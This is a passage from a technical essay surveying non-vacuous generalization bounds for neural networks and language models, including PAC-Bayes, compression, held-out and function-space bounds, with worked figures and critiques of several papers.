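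The proof starts with a single function h, whose training error is usually close to its true error. The average of exp(n·kl) over random training sets is at most 2√n. The same bound holds after averaging over functions drawn from P, because P does not depend on the data. Markov's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the average of exp(n·kl) over P is at most 2√n/δ.

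The last step moves from an average under P to an average under Q. For any quantity X that depends on h, the average of X under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(X) under P. Setting X = n·kl gives the theorem.

### The 600-unit network again

Dziugaite and Roy applied this to their MNIST networks. Their prior is a normal distribution centred on the random initial weights, with the same variance λ for every weight. Their posterior is centred on the final weights and has a separate variance s for each one. A weight that starts at w₀ and ends at w then adds

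½ [s/λ − 1 − ln(s/λ) + (w − w₀)²/λ]

to the KL divergence. A weight that does not move and tolerates as much noise as the prior contains costs nothing. Moving a weight by a tenth of the prior's standard deviation costs 0.005, and halving its noise costs 0.32. The 600-unit network has 471,601 weights, so at a training error of 2.8% the average cost has to stay below about 0.066 for the bound to beat guessing.

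Dziugaite and Roy trained the network as usual, then ran another 200,000 optimization steps that adjusted the weights and their noise to make the bound small. The final KL divergence was 5,144, or 0.011 per weight, and the randomized network had a training error of 2.8%. The right-hand side of the theorem is therefore (5,144 + 10)/55,000 = 0.094. The bound on the true error rate is the largest p for which kl(0.028‖p) is at most 0.094, which is 0.161. The square-root form would give a weaker bound of 0.245.

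The guarantee of 16.1% applies to the randomized network, whose test error is 3.4%. It does not cover the original network, whose test error is 1.8%. One can get a deterministic classifier, though still not the original network, by taking a majority vote over many random draws of the weights. The vote is wrong only if at least half the draws are wrong, so its error is at most twice their average error, which gives a bound of 32.2%.

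The bound is small because the labels follow a pattern. Listing 55,000 two-class labels takes up to 55,000 × ln 2 ≈ 38,100 nats, while the noisy network reproduces 97% of them with a KL divergence of only 5,144 nats. With random labels, the KL divergence rose to 201,131 nats, more than five times the amount needed to list the labels. The square-root term alone is then 1.35, so the bound is vacuous, as it must be for random labels. The inverted form of the bound, which is always below 1, gives about 0.99.

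The bound ranks networks less well. Across the six networks that Dziugaite and Roy trained on true labels, it ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The network with three hidden layers had the lowest test error, 1.3%, but the second-highest bound, 20.1%.

Later work made PAC-Bayes bounds much tighter by training the prior on part of the data. Göring and colleagues report that María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a bound of about 2.3% on MNIST for a randomized network with a test error of about 1.4%. As the earlier comparison with held-out checks showed, most of the tightness of such bounds can come from the examples held out to evaluate them.

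### Short descriptions in place of weight counts

A compression bound is the finite-class bound applied to a network that someone has managed to write down in few bits. One fixes a file format before seeing the data. If all files of C bits together get a share of about 1/C², and each of the 2^C files gets an equal part of it, then a function stored in C bits has ln(1/P(f)) of about C ln 2 + 2 ln C. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

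true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

To use a compression bound, one trains a network with any method, compresses it, and measures the compressed network's training error and file size. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the bound on test error is 47 percentage points above the training error for a 100-kilobyte file and 15 points above it for a 10-kilobyte file.

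*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), by Wenda Zhou and colleagues, reported the earlier ImageNet bound of 96.5% and a bound of 46% on MNIST. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues lowered these bounds to about 94% and 11.6%. They trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into a full set of weights, and then rounded those numbers to a few distinct values. On CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 99% error, their bound was 94.6%.

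A bound of 11.6% error from 60,000 MNIST images requires extreme compression. Even if the compressed network makes no training errors and one uses the sharper kl form of the bound, its description can be at most about 1.3 kilobytes. The guarantee applies only to the compressed network. An ordinary network of the same design has an error of about 1%, but the theorem does not bound that error unless someone also bounds how often the two networks disagree.

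Compression bounds correctly become vacuous when a network fits random labels. A network that reproduces n random labels also encodes those labels, and for almost all labelings, no file format fixed in advance can shorten the encoding much. With ten classes, the encoding takes at least about n ln 10 nats, which adds √(ln 10/2) ≈ 1.07 to the training error in the bound, regardless of n. A small file that reproduces the training labels is therefore evidence that the network found some regularity in them.

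### Language models

The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and it has no upper limit. This is a problem for a compression bound, which multiplies its square-root term by the range of the loss and so needs that range to be finite. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) solved this by smoothing the predictions, which means mixing them with a uniform distribution over all tokens. For example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 10% share for the uniform part, no token has a probability below 0.000002, and the loss is at most 19 bits. Guessing uniformly at random has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a bound above that is vacuous.

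Lotfi and colleagues made the descriptions short enough by restricting training to low-rank changes of the weight matrices, and then to a small random subspace of those changes. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion weights. Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds.

The tokens in a document depend on each other, so the 2023 bounds counted documents as examples. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, note that these bounds are vacuous for models with billions of weights, and that the compressed models write poor text. Their own bounds count tokens. This works because, given the text so far, the loss on the next token differs from its expected value by an amount that averages to zero. Sums of such differences are martingales, which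 obey inequalities much like Hoeffding's even though the tokens are not independent.

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, and its training data contain a trillion tokens in a billion documents. With the 19-bit range, counting tokens instead of documents reduces the penalty from about 190 bits per token to about 5.9. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B using far milder compression, such as rounding the weights after training. These are the first such bounds for models that people use in practice.

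The token-level guarantee is weaker in one respect, since a model could satisfy it and still do worse on new documents. The martingale argument compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given the text before it, so it bounds the average loss only on newly sampled next tokens that follow passages from the training data.

Another group of bounds covers learning a prompt for a fixed model. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech and searched for a good prompt with at most 160 labeled examples. Their prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text, so natural phrases get a small complexity penalty. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a log-probability of −17, a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 11.2% and an error bound of 46.8%.

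A longer prompt, optimized for accuracy alone, had a lower training error of 8.7% but a higher test error of 14.1%. Its log-probability was −83 and its bound was vacuous, at 1.63. The best bound is only just below the 50% error of guessing on two balanced classes. It also assumes that the language model had not learned from the test examples during training, which is hard to check for a public dataset.

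### Certifying the network itself

For any two classifiers, the error of one is at most the error of the other plus the rate at which they disagree, which can be estimated without labels. Bazinet and colleagues use this to bound the error of an unmodified network through a simpler surrogate that already has a good bound. On CIFAR-10, they proved an upper bound of 17.4% on the error of a ResNet-18 whose test error was 5.8%.

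Sample compression can supply a surrogate when a learner would return the same classifier from a small part of its training set. The other examples then act almost like a test set, except that the bound includes a penalty for choosing the subset. If 500 of 60,000 images determine the classifier, that penalty makes the bound on the generalization gap about 16 percentage points. Negrea and colleagues used their surrogate to analyse a learner, whereas this one gives a bound that can be computed. It requires a set of unlabeled images that were not used in training.

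Göring and colleagues bound a network's error using its last hidden layer. They split the training set into five parts and, for each part, train a separate network on the other four. They then measure the error of a nearest-neighbour rule on the part left out. This rule gives an image the most common label among the training images with the most similar activations in the last hidden layer. They add to this error the rate at which the rule disagrees with its own network and the rate at which that network disagrees with the one trained on all the data.

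Göring and colleagues report a bound of 13.0% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the test error is 4.7%. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the bound is 44.6% and the test error is 19.4%. They believe this is the first non-vacuous bound on CIFAR-100 for an unmodified network trained from scratch. They also report a bound of 23.1% on ImageNet, but it applies to a nearest-neighbour rule on the features of a pretrained model.

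These are held-out checks, and Göring and colleagues place their proof in that tradition. The nearest-neighbour rule makes the bound looser than using the network's held-out error directly. The network can be wrong only if the rule is wrong or the two disagree, so its error on the held-out images is at most the sum of those two rates. The rule is still useful for diagnosis, since it shows whether a failure comes from the signals or from the final layer that uses them.

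### Two bounds that take no account of the labels

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks. For a large vision transformer with a validation error of 20%, the bound is 30%. They divide the input space into regions, and their bound is the training error plus terms that depend on how many training images fall into each region, but not on the network or the labels.

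This bound cannot be right for trained networks. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels had a training error of 4.8%. The added terms were at most 30 percentage points for the vision transformer, and changing the labels does not change them, so the bound for Inception would be about 35% at most. Its real error was 99.9%. The proof treats the training examples as independent draws once the model is given, which holds for a model chosen in advance but not for one trained on the same examples. Bazinet and colleagues also classify this kind of bound as vacuous.

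Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, puts the prior on data distributions instead of weights. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a random probability distribution centered on a fixed one, here uniform. Conditioning on the training set gives a posterior concentrated on the training examples. Drawing a data distribution from the posterior and training a network on it gives a randomized predictor. Processing data cannot increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the posterior and prior on weights is at most the divergence between the posterior and prior on data distributions, however many weights there are.

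For a convolutional network with 4.2 million weights on MNIST, the resulting bound is 8.8%, against a test error of 0.8%. A conventional bound on the same weights is 947%. For all six networks Vashishtha tested, the bound is the training error plus 8.7 percentage points. This penalty depends only on the number of images in each of 256 cells, so a network that memorized random labels would also get a bound of about 9%, even though its true error would be 90%.

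The error comes from grouping the data into cells, which can only reduce the KL divergence. Vashishtha notes that the exact divergence is the supremum over all possible partitions, so the 256-cell figure is a lower bound on the divergence the theorem requires. With a uniform base distribution, the exact divergence is infinite because the posterior gives every training image a positive probability and the prior gives it zero probability.

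The 947% figure also overstates how loose bounds on weights are. Vashishtha's comparison uses a prior with variance 1 and the same noise for every weight, which gives a KL divergence of about 2.5 per weight, over 200 times the per-weight value for the 600-unit network. Dziugaite and Roy's bound for a network with 2.4 million weights was 22%.

### The price of each bound

The remaining bounds make different sacrifices:

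| Bound | Limit (test error) | Covers the original network | Deterministic model | Prior independent of the data | Held-out or extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, two-class MNIST | 16.1% (1.8%) | no | no | yes | none |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, MNIST | 2.3% (1.4%) | no | no | no | part of the training set |
| Lotfi and colleagues (2022), MNIST | 11.6% (about 1%) | no, a compressed copy | yes | yes | none |
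| Madras and colleagues, hate speech | 46.8% (11.2%) | only the choice of prompt | yes | yes | none |
| Bazinet and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 17.4% (5.8%) | yes | yes | yes, for the surrogate | unlabeled images |
| Göring and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 13.0% (4.7%) | yes | yes | no prior needed | a fifth of the training set in turn, and unlabeled images |

The test error listed in the table for Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues is for the randomized network. Both bounds that cover the original network need data that at least one of the networks involved was not trained on.

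### Wilson's case for the older theory

Wilson argues that bounds of this type already remove most of the mystery about why deep networks generalize. Wilson proposes keeping a very flexible class of functions and adding a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some functions over others that rules none out. The usual remedy for overfitting is to restrict the class instead.

The simplest example is a degree-15 polynomial with larger penalties on the coefficients of higher-degree terms. When the data follow a straight line, the penalty pushes those coefficients towards zero, but the model can still use them when the data are more complicated. In Wilson's experiments, it predicted at least as well as a quadratic and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial at all data sizes on three problems. A degree-150 polynomial with the same kind of penalty fits structured data sensibly and can also pass through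 every point of pure noise. Its ability to fit noise would make a Rademacher bound vacuous, but the bound with unequal shares can still be small.

Wilson recommends a prior based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the function. Nobody can compute that length, but the size of any compressed file that encodes the function gives an upper limit on it. Training does not have to use the prior, and a badly chosen prior only makes the bound looser. Wilson concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did", although the paper leaves open questions such as how networks learn useful features.

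The argument is convincing about capacity, since it shows that a class able to fit noise can have a small bound and that neural networks are not special in this respect. It is less convincing about benign overfitting. Suppose that 10% of two-class labels are wrong at random. A network that fits all the labels also encodes which ones are wrong, which takes at least 0.325 nats per example. Even in the sharper kl form, the bound is then at least about 28%, although the best possible error is 10%. Certifying a compressed copy that doesn't fit the noise avoids this problem, but the bound then doesn't apply to the network that overfitted. For linear regression, the norm-based bound of Koehler and colleagues does not have this problem.

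### Occam's razor

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, raise a philosophical objection to explanations like Wilson's. Classical theory proves that small function classes generalize under any data distribution. The new explanations instead rely on the simplicity of an individual function, such as a short description or a small norm. How short a function's description is depends on the language used, and an encoding that shortens one function's description can lengthen another's. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to generalization, and they argue that the word "simplicity" is now used in place of a theorem.

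Defenders could offer the bound with unequal shares as such a theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues classify it as a form of structural risk minimization, an older method that trades fit against the complexity of a class. At most 2^C functions have descriptions of C bits, so a function with a short description belongs to a small class fixed in advance. The theorem would hold equally well for a file format in which some erratic function takes one bit and every ordinary image classifier takes a gigabyte. It gives tighter bounds for functions with short descriptions in the chosen format, and nothing in the mathematics makes those functions simple in any other sense.

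They add that compression bounds are tight only when the networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, so the explanation depends on an assumption about the learning problem. I think this is half right, because the bound does not assume compressibility. If the compressed network turns out to be small after training, the bound is tight without any further assumption about images. The theorem does not explain why a compression format chosen in advance suits photographs so well, or why gradient descent finds networks that compress.

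Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to fill this gap. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they find implausible as a general claim. Another is that people may collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. The most concrete proposals concern particular kinds of data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for example, argue that natural images have characteristic statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the usual bias towards simple functions suits image classification but works less well on tabular data.

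### Whether a small number explains anything

Zhang and Louis find that the tightness of the 2022 compression bounds from Lotfi and colleagues is misleading. Much of the bound is the compressed network's training error, which is large even though the original network has almost none. The KL divergence also stays nearly constant as the training set grows, so the complexity term shrinks mainly because the formula divides by the training set size n, as it would for any learner with a constant KL divergence.

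Zhang and Louis prefer a PAC-Bayes bound that works with functions instead of weights, which Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed in 2020. The prior is the distribution of functions that a network computes when its weights are random. The posterior is the same distribution restricted to functions that make no training errors. Its KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/P(S)), where P(S) is the probability that random weights fit the training set S. With 10,000 examples and P(S) = e^−2,000, the error bound is about 18%. Random weights are far less likely to fit random labels, so the bound is higher for them.

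In Zhang and Louis's experiments, this bound was close to the measured errors and ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty. It also rose steadily as they corrupted more labels. The guarantee is for a network drawn at random from all those that fit the data, so it does not cover the one gradient descent found, and it has the same value for every optimizer. They estimate the probability in the bound by approximating the network with a Gaussian process, a simpler model that does not learn features from the data, so the bound cannot reflect any improvement from feature learning.
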